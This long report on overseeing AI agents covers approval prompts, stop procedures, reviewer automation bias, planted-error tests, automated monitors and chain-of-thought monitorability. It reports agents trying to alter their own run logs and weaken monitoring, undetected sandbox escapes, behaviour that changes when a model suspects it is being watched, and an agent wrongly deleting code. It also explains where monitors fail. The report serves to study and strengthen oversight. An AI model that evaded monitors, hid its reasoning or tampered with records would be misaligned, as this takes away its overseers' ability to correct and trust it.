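Prior approval is the only form of oversight that can reliably prevent a harm that takes seconds, such as the theft of customers' passwords. But it causes delay, since the agent does nothing until someone answers. An agent that needed approval for every step would spend most of its time waiting, and the overseer would have little time for anything else.

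Under monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches its activity or waits for an alert, which may come from an automated monitor. This works if the person can react before the harm is complete. An overseer might notice an agent rewriting the wrong files and stop it after ten, but could not stop a single command that deletes every file at once. DIN's draft treats continuous monitoring and alert-triggered intervention as separate kinds of measure. It has sections on how quickly people must react and on cases where it is technically impossible for them to intervene in real time.

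Reviewing samples afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm in them, but it can show how often the agent goes wrong, what kinds of mistake it makes and whether the approval rules cover the right actions. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine. A radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report for one patient, while a designer provides "systemic oversight" by tracking the system's performance over many patients and eventually retraining it. They add a compliance layer, in which someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

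A deployer can use all three forms of oversight on the same agent. The coding agent might need approval to access customer data, be monitored when it changes live software, and be reviewed only occasionally when it edits a draft on a test machine.

### Permission prompts, limits and approval gates

A permission prompt is the simplest way to require approval before an agent acts. The agent pauses, shows the action it proposes and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. How useful the prompt is depends on the information in it. For example, a user who sees "Delete 4,312 customer records, with no backup" has a reason to refuse that they wouldn't get from "Run cleanup script?"

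Many approval prompts also offer to allow the same kind of action from then on. This saves time, but the permission may be much broader than the user realises. For example, someone who permanently allows an agent to run Python programs has allowed it to do almost anything such a program can do on that machine.

Limits on tools and spending reduce the number of decisions people have to make. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent may reach, from "action control", which also governs the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Action control is checked at the moment the agent acts. An agent could then be allowed to read customer records to fix a fault, but be unable to send them outside the company.

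An AI agent needs a daily spending limit as well as a limit per payment. With only a $50 limit per payment, an agent could spend $5,000 in a hundred payments. Software outside the agent's control should enforce both limits, because a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model may fail if the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in a web page.

A deployer can require approval for actions that nobody can undo, and prevent users from switching this requirement off. These actions might include payments, messages to people outside the company, publication, and deletion of data that has no backup. The deployer can shorten this list by making more actions reversible, for example by having the system hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and keep deleted files for a month.

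### How much reviewing everything costs

Reviewing every decision an AI system makes, rather than a selection, leaves little time for each one. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses.

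Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 5 of them harmful. Fifty of the actions are irreversible, including 4 of the harmful ones. The detection rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if reviewers catch more harmful actions when they have more time.

| | Review every action | Review only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Time per action | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
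| Total time per day | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Harmful actions among those reviewed | 5 | 4 |
| Share of these that the reviewer detects | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 3 | 3.6 |
| Irreversible harmful actions missed, on average | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Selective review, which checks only irreversible actions, catches more harmful actions than full review in less than a third of the time. The benefit is larger for irreversible harmful actions, of which full review misses four times as many (last row). Selective review always misses the fifth harmful action because it is reversible, but someone can still repair that one if they notice it later.

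The result depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the system wrongly labels one of the four irreversible harmful actions as reversible, the reviewer sees only three and catches 2.7 on average, fewer than under full review. Selective review would still let through slightly fewer irreversible harmful actions, 1.3 compared with 1.6. With two such mistakes, the reviewer catches only 1.8 harmful actions and 2.2 irreversible ones get through, so selective review is worse than full review on both measures.

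Sorting an agent's actions into reversible and irreversible ones is difficult because the same action can be either, depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file can be undone if there is a backup, but the agent may have already deleted the backup. Reading a customer database changes nothing, but if the agent then sends the contents outside the company, that can't be undone. Sorting by tool name also fails for general tools such as a command line, which can list files or erase a disk. The agent could label its own actions, but then its mistakes or deception would also affect the safeguard.

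A cautious deployer would therefore send doubtful actions to the reviewer. If this doubled the number of reviewed actions to 100, at three minutes each they would take five hours to review, which is still much less time than reviewing every action.

Alternatively, the deployer could use the time it saved to check a sample of the other 950 actions. At three minutes each, a reviewer could check 100 in five hours. The sample would include the remaining harmful action only about one day in ten, so sampling is a poor way to catch it. Over several months, though, the deployer could learn from the samples how often harmful or irreversible actions are sorted incorrectly, and correct the sorting rules.

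### Stopping an agent in a safe state

Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state" because an abrupt stop can itself do damage. If an agent is moving customer accounts from one database to another, cutting it off halfway may leave some accounts in both and others in neither. Closing the chat window may also fail to stop a program that the agent has already started on a server. A full stop procedure for the coding agent could have these steps:

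1. The system blocks any new action by the agent.
2. It finishes the operation in progress, or undoes it, whichever leaves the data consistent.
3. It stops any other agents to which the first one has delegated work, and cancels the tasks they have scheduled.
4. It withdraws the agent's passwords and access keys.
5. It saves a record of what the agent had done and what remains unfinished, so that a person can decide whether to resume.

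This order suits an agent that is merely confused. If the agent is sending passwords to an outsider, the overseer should first withdraw its access and then repair the database. An overseer therefore needs an orderly stop, an emergency stop, and enough training to know which to use.

The emergency stop should work through the company's own servers and accounts rather than rely on the agent, because a malfunctioning agent may fail to follow a typed instruction to stop. If the agent holds keys to other companies' services, the overseer also needs a way to cancel those keys quickly.

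The overseer on duty should be able to stop a single run without anyone else's approval. Suspending the whole system, which Article 26 requires of the deployer when it suspects a wider risk, is a bigger decision. A deployer may reasonably reserve it for someone more senior, provided that person is always reachable. Withdrawing a model from every customer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the government's order, is a bigger decision still.

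### A company rule that models must accept shutdown

Stop controls work better if the model does not try to get around them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks Microsoft assesses, and defines it partly as a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On 14 September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. The draft is intended to keep people in meaningful control as AI approaches superintelligence, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

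Under Microsoft's draft code, models may not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that this is one of several red lines that neither users nor the businesses building on the models can override. Models must also stay within their assigned task and may not expand their own goals. Any agents they delegate work to must follow safety limits at least as strict. Those agents must also honour shutdown instructions, since they could otherwise keep running after an overseer stops the main agent.

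The restriction to authorised people protects against outsiders disabling an agent by hiding a stop instruction in a web page. The draft sets out a chain of command and instructs models to resist attempts to change the core rules through outside content. For this to work, a deployer would have to tell the system who its overseers are and give those overseers a channel that outsiders cannot imitate.

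Microsoft had not used its draft code in training when it released the code, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), so the draft does not yet show how the company's models behave. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. Training a model on such a rule makes it more likely to obey but cannot guarantee that it will, just as training it to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak.

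Testers could measure how well the rule works by interrupting a model at random points in long tasks. The most informative trials would be those in which stopping means failing the task. THE Journal reports that the draft addresses this conflict between stopping and finishing by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that stops in 99 out of 100 trials would still need an external stop control in case it fails to stop.

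## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The comparison of full and selective review assumed that a reviewer given three minutes per action catches 90% of the harmful ones. Detection rates in experiments have been much lower. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's requests in 2026, people rejected only 13.6% of them. Doctors who check AI diagnoses often do better, but some still abandon a correct answer after the AI suggests a wrong one. Some critics conclude that laws should stop relying on human oversight.

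### The case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents on how officials should oversee the algorithms that courts, police forces and welfare agencies use. Some restrict only decisions made with no human involvement, so an agency can comply by having someone click "confirm". Others let officials overrule the software, and the strictest ones require "meaningful" review without defining it. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these documents require.

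When people overrule algorithms, they often do so in the wrong cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions have frequently detained defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London made the opposite mistake and trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

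Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers cannot correct faulty software, because the requirement can make the software look safe enough to use. Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, so it required judges to keep their discretion and to see a list of known concerns. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it is allowed to change decisions, and in that case the court's worries about errors still apply.

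Reviewers can also get the blame for a system's errors. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make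 the accident worse, but the designers had not given them the reading they needed, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

An employee who approves a coding agent's request to run an unreadable script could be in much the same position. The log would record who clicked "approve", but not that the employee had ten seconds to decide and couldn't tell what the script would do.

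In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies and commentators can use it to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does. EU data protection law gives companies a reason to do this, since some of its protections apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The paper does not measure how common humanwashing is, but it usefully suggests asking what effect the person is supposed to have on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

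### How doctors respond to wrong AI advice

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee MRI scans. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. In 132 of the 290 errors that clinicians made with AI help (45.5%), the AI diagnosis was wrong and the clinician had read the scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed those errors to automation bias.

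The AI misled clinicians in 1.7% of the 8,000 readings, not in nearly half of them, and corrected them in 10.4%, so their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. That was also better than the AI alone, which was right about 91% of the time. When the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly without it, the clinician still gave the right answer about three times in four.

The clinicians were poor judges of their own bias. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. A company therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they are too trusting.

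The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

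The experimenters invented the AI product and chose its error rate, so these figures show how far misplaced trust can mislead experts but not how often it does in hospitals. Another experiment had a similar result. Doctors who received wrong AI advice made the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, according to RSNA, a society of radiologists.

### Whether people and AI do better together

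*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, to assess whether adding a person helps overall. An experiment on wrong advice cannot show this, because the AI is usually right. The paper reports differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that researchers can compare tests with different scoring.

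People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination gained when people were better than the AI at the task and lost when the AI was better. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
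| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If this is right, human reviewers will add less as AI improves, at least when they judge the same thing as the AI from the same information.

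The overall pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain.

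Wilson and colleagues infer from the 2024 analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the analysis doesn't show this. A team can do worse than a very good AI alone and still do better than the same people did with a worse AI.

Both analyses measure average performance, but oversight is also meant to prevent rare, serious errors. A reviewer who delays an agent and rejects some good work may lower the average and still be worth having if they stop the one command that would have deleted the customer database.

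### What users of coding agents approve

The most detailed published figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue", the loss of attention that comes from clicking "approve" repeatedly. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

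A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were safe. To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

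Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

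Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. So shorter sessions would help less than the phrase "approval fatigue" suggests. People may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, or may not understand the commands they see.

Many users had also largely given up reviewing. In June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had given it standing permission to run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

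### What carries over from advisers to agents

Most of the evidence is about AI advisers, which give a diagnosis, a score or a match and leave the decision to a person. Only the last experiment in the table involves an agent. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and the AI was wrong more often in some than in others.

| Reviewers | What the AI produced | Share of its errors that reviewers caught |
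|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Diagnoses from knee scans | About 67% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammogram ratings | 45.5% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammogram ratings | 19.8% |
| Doctors who also saw an explanation | Diagnoses | 23.6% to 26.1% |
| Professional software testers | A coding agent's commands | 13.6% |

People tend to accept what the machine proposes in both settings. Harm from bad overrides is less of a concern when someone approves an agent's actions, because they can only allow or block them, whereas a judge or a doctor can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Blocking a safe action usually just causes a delay, although it could do real damage if the action was an urgent security fix.

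Users of agents may also know something that the agent doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that full automation may not be the best choice when people have information the AI lacks. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. The person who gives an instruction knows what they meant by it. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so the experiment hardly tested this advantage.

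In other ways, agents are harder to review. A radiologist can see the whole scan, but an agent's user sees one step at a time. A step that writes a file may look harmless until a later command runs that file. Gaube and colleagues warn that when several AI systems interact, overseeing them in real time may not be feasible.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who has approved 500 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. People are also poorly suited to watching passively for long periods, as Gaube and colleagues note. Both problems grow as AI improves, because errors become rarer, and Bauer argues that people's ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good.

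Time pressure makes this worse. Some organisations set productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the AI's output quickly. People may also speed up without any target. In the knee experiment, clinicians averaged 14 seconds per scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it. Faster reading is one reason hospitals buy such tools, but it leaves less time to notice a wrong diagnosis.

Unclear authority can stop a reviewer from acting on an error they notice. Gaube and colleagues mapped the oversight of a hiring system and found two formally designated overseers, each of whom could leave a problem to the other. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, warns that a clinician without the independence to challenge the machine's output can become a "procedural confirmer" of it.

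Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualified them for the job. Green cites older automation research that found that people's abilities deteriorate when machines take over part of their work, while the remaining work can become harder. How quickly this happens with generative AI is uncertain, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 analysis does not cover long-term skill retention.

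Some outputs are too hard for the reviewer to judge. Organisations often adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. A frontier model can write a program in a minute that would take an engineer a day to check. A stop button is little use to an engineer who can't tell whether the program is safe.

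### Measures that may improve reviewers

Training is the most common proposal. According to research that Green cites, it can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. The clinicians in the knee experiment had seen examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses beforehand, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI completely. The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show how this preparation affected their errors. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without pooling evidence on whether they work.

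Designers can also show how confident the AI is, or explain its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither made a significant difference. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but that does not mean explanations help people catch errors. In the experiment that RSNA reports, doctors saw either a local explanation, about the individual case, or a global one, about how the system works in general. When the AI was right, doctors with local explanations were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Local explanations led doctors to trust the AI more quickly whether or not it was right. Since most advice is correct, quicker trust can raise average accuracy without making anyone better at catching mistakes.

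Having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion looks more promising, and Green reports that people can do better this way. For example, a recruiter could rank ten applicants before opening the software's ranking. This takes longer, so it suits a sample of cases or the most important ones.

The system could also withhold the AI's advice where it is most likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated that from existing readings and did not test it with clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding advice helps when people outperform the AI, but that showing all of it is better when the AI outperforms them. The method works only for AI that gives advice, because someone reviewing an agent needs to see the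 action it proposes.

Limits on workload address the decline over long sessions and give people time to check. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a study of hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. Besides reserving prompts for serious actions, deployers can ask people to approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users may have rejected many of the plans because they disliked the approach, not because they saw a danger, so plan approval still needs testing with planted hazards.

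### Measuring oversight as a detection task

Gaube and colleagues propose treating review as signal detection, in which the reviewer looks for rare signals among many harmless events. A deployer can measure how well a reviewer does this by planting test errors in the normal flow of work. It has to record how many planted errors and how many harmless actions the reviewer stops. The hypothetical reviewers below each see 1,000 actions, 20 of which are planted errors.

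| Reviewer | Planted errors stopped (of 20) | Harmless actions stopped (of 980) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Rejects one action in ten at random | 2 | 98 | 88.4% |
| Looks for danger | 14 | 49 | 94.5% |

The reviewer who approves everything makes the most correct decisions but provides no protection. A company that judged its reviewers by accuracy, or by how seldom they interrupted useful work, would reward that reviewer. Rejecting more actions doesn't prove skill either, since the random reviewer stops twice as many harmless actions as the reviewer who looks for danger.

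Twenty planted errors are too few to judge one person fairly. Someone who stops 14 of them could have a true detection rate between about 46% and 88%. Stopping 140 of 200 would narrow the range to roughly 63% to 76%, so a deployer should pool results across months or a team. The planted errors must also be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

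Planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert by making errors more frequent, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this. The measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate for real errors, because reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and nobody can plant a kind of failure they haven't thought of.

If reviewers miss too many planted errors, the next task is to find out why. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A reviewer who never saw which database a command would delete needs a better prompt. One who saw the name but did not react may need a lighter workload. One who did not know that the database held live customer data needs training.

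### Review by institutions

Green proposes that institutions decide whether to use an algorithm at all, instead of relying on individuals to correct it case by case. A government agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would make the agency's leaders responsible for a decision they control, instead of making a clerk responsible for errors the clerk may be unable to see.

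Public approval would be hard to apply to a private company that updates its coding agent every few weeks. The requirement for evidence would be easier to apply. A developer can run a trial with planted errors before release, as Anthropic did before it changed Claude Code's default, and a deployer can repeat it with its own staff. If a large developer committed to such trials in its published framework, the auditors that Illinois requires could eventually check whether it had run them.

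A committee that wants to launch a product may also fail, by testing reviewers on easy errors or accepting a low detection rate. But outsiders can examine a published detection rate and the test behind it, whereas they cannot see how carefully an employee read a prompt.

### When review is worth requiring

Human review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as what the user meant or whether a database is still in use. The reviewer must also have few enough decisions to spend time on each, and be able to understand the action and block it before it takes effect. Someone who approves hundreds of shell commands a day meets almost none of these conditions, while a database's owner deciding whether an agent may delete it can meet them all.

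The evidence therefore supports requiring approval only for a short list of serious actions, along with a duty to measure how many planted errors reviewers stop. Bauer points out that assigning and training overseers, as EU law will require for high-risk systems, is a poor proxy for whether they can catch an error. Regulators would learn much more by asking what share of planted errors the reviewers caught.

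If reviewers often miss errors even with enough time and information, the deployer should limit what the agent can do. For example, if the agent cannot access the customer database, no reviewer has to catch a request to delete it. If the deployer grants access anyway, it should be held responsible for the resulting harm, because it knew from its own tests that the reviewer would probably miss the error.

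## Using automated monitors to oversee AI agents

Human testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's test, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of them. Developers put AI monitors between agents and the people responsible for them partly because of results like this, and partly because agents take too many actions for people to review. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 actions take one person more than a working day to read, so a company running 5,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day would need over 5,000 people to read them all.

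An automated monitor reads what an agent does and flags what a person should review. The monitor is typically another frontier model, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's "monitorability" as the degree to which others can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's tests indicate that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening.

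### From a log to a human decision

Suppose an employee tells the coding agent to copy customers' passwords and calls the job a security test. Automated monitoring could bring the case to a person in five steps:

1. The system logs the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs. It also logs the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write down before they act.
2. The monitor reads the log and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it looks.
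3. Software compares the score with a threshold, say 60.
4. The score is 85, so the system alerts the person on duty and attaches the relevant part of the log.
5. The person asks who authorised the test, then stops the run or lets it continue.

A monitor can only flag what the system has logged. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) want logs to cover what users asked for, what agents did, and any changes to the agents' tasks or permissions. They warn that the memory systems of current agents may not let investigators trace an incident, particularly when several agents share a job.

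The agent must also be unable to edit the log. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' written reasoning revealed these attempts, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

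A blocking monitor holds each of an agent's actions until it has scored that action. Like human approval, this can prevent harm that would happen within seconds, but it slows the agent down. A two-second check on each of 1,000 actions adds about 33 minutes. The monitor also has to score each action without evidence from what the agent does next.

A reviewing monitor reads the log while the agent keeps working or after it has finished. It can spend longer on each case and consider a whole sequence of actions, but it cannot prevent the first harmful action. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor for its internal coding agents. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes it as a background layer that reviews the agents' work with little delay.

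Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers can combine fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic checks of accumulated logs. A fast classifier might not flag an agent exporting 50 customer records, but a monthly log check could reveal that the agent had done so every day.

UK AISI added real-time monitoring to its highest-risk cyber tests in 2026, after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people. It paused the highest-risk tests and, before resuming them, also tightened controls on internet access and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Combining monitoring with other safeguards is sensible because an agent without internet access cannot reach outsiders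 even if the monitor misses something.

### Missed cases and alert overload

A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but also produces more false alarms. The table shows a hypothetical company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day, 20 of them harmful. The last column multiplies the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags by the share of harmless runs that it does not flag. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, uses this measure so that a monitor cannot score well by flagging everything or nothing.

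| Alert threshold | Harmful runs flagged (of 20) | Harmless runs flagged | Daily review time, at ten minutes an alert | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | About 2,000 | About 336 hours | 0.93 |
| 60 | 16 | About 200 | About 36 hours | 0.80 |
| 90 | 10 | About 10 | About 3 hours | 0.50 |

The lowest threshold has the best combined score, but it would require 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. Five reviewers could open only about 240 of the 2,019 alerts and, if they picked at random, would reach about two of the harmful runs. With the threshold at 60, the same five people could open every alert and see all 16 harmful runs that the monitor flagged. Keeping the low threshold but reviewing the highest scores first would have much the same effect as raising the threshold.

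The combined score is useful for comparing monitors or models, but a company must also choose a threshold that catches harmful runs without flagging more runs than its staff can review. Sidhu and colleagues expect this balance to become harder to strike as AI systems and their monitors grow. A better monitor would help by catching more harmful runs without raising more false alarms.

Companies also need other ways to learn of failures, such as a place for customers to report a strange email from an agent. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered all kinds of production incidents, so the share may differ for misbehaving agents.

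### What written reasoning adds

An action often looks the same whether the motive is good or bad. An agent that deletes a folder may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and its written reasoning may show which it is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

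The benefit of letting monitors read an agent's reasoning varies between models. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested whether monitors could catch agents that were secretly completing a side task. Access to the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points, but the effect was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have omitted useful details. Monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

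When the monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning, their success seemed to depend on how capable the agent was compared with the monitor. METR measured capability by "time horizon", roughly the length of task a model can complete. This dependence on relative capability is awkward for a developer testing its most capable model, because no stronger model is available to monitor it. A company that uses a small monitor to save money should expect to catch less each time it upgrades the agent, unless it upgrades the monitor too.

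Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called an AI agent's written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports later research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Password theft leaves other evidence, such as a connection to an outside server. Deliberately bad advice about which supplier to choose may leave none, so a company should not count on a monitor to catch it.

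### Why written reasoning may reveal less in future

Written reasoning is most informative when a model needs to write to solve a hard problem and has little control over what it writes. Models are becoming less dependent on writing to solve such problems and more able to control what they write.

AISI tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. The previous best was about six minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less it has to include in its written reasoning, though skill at mathematics does not show that a model can plan misconduct unseen.

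OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to the ability to reason without writing. Models that predicted text better were also better at this kind of reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture improved it too. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and asks every frontier developer to publish the relationship between text prediction and unwritten reasoning for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Developers can hardly avoid the problem by being more careful, because improving text prediction is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

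The evidence on the second condition has become less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that further training after pretraining quickly made them worse at it. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

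A developer can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training rewards or penalises the content of that reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would then overestimate how much its behaviour had improved.

OpenAI aims to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, but has sometimes done so by accident. A developer that relies on written reasoning should say in its plan whether it follows this rule, and should disclose any breach, because a breach makes the monitor's later results harder to trust.

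### How much monitors still catch

AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to the models' actions. Researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for a newer, unnamed model was 32%.

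The 45% figure excludes runs that the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that stronger sandboxes also make monitoring easier.

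Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Detection rates measured in tests may therefore be higher or lower than those in real use, and nobody yet knows by how much.

Researchers disagree about how long this kind of monitoring will remain useful. AISI's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and expected much of today's oversight to erode unless developers act. Taylor, speaking personally, still considered current oversight "pretty decent" because people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, some properties that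 support monitoring were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

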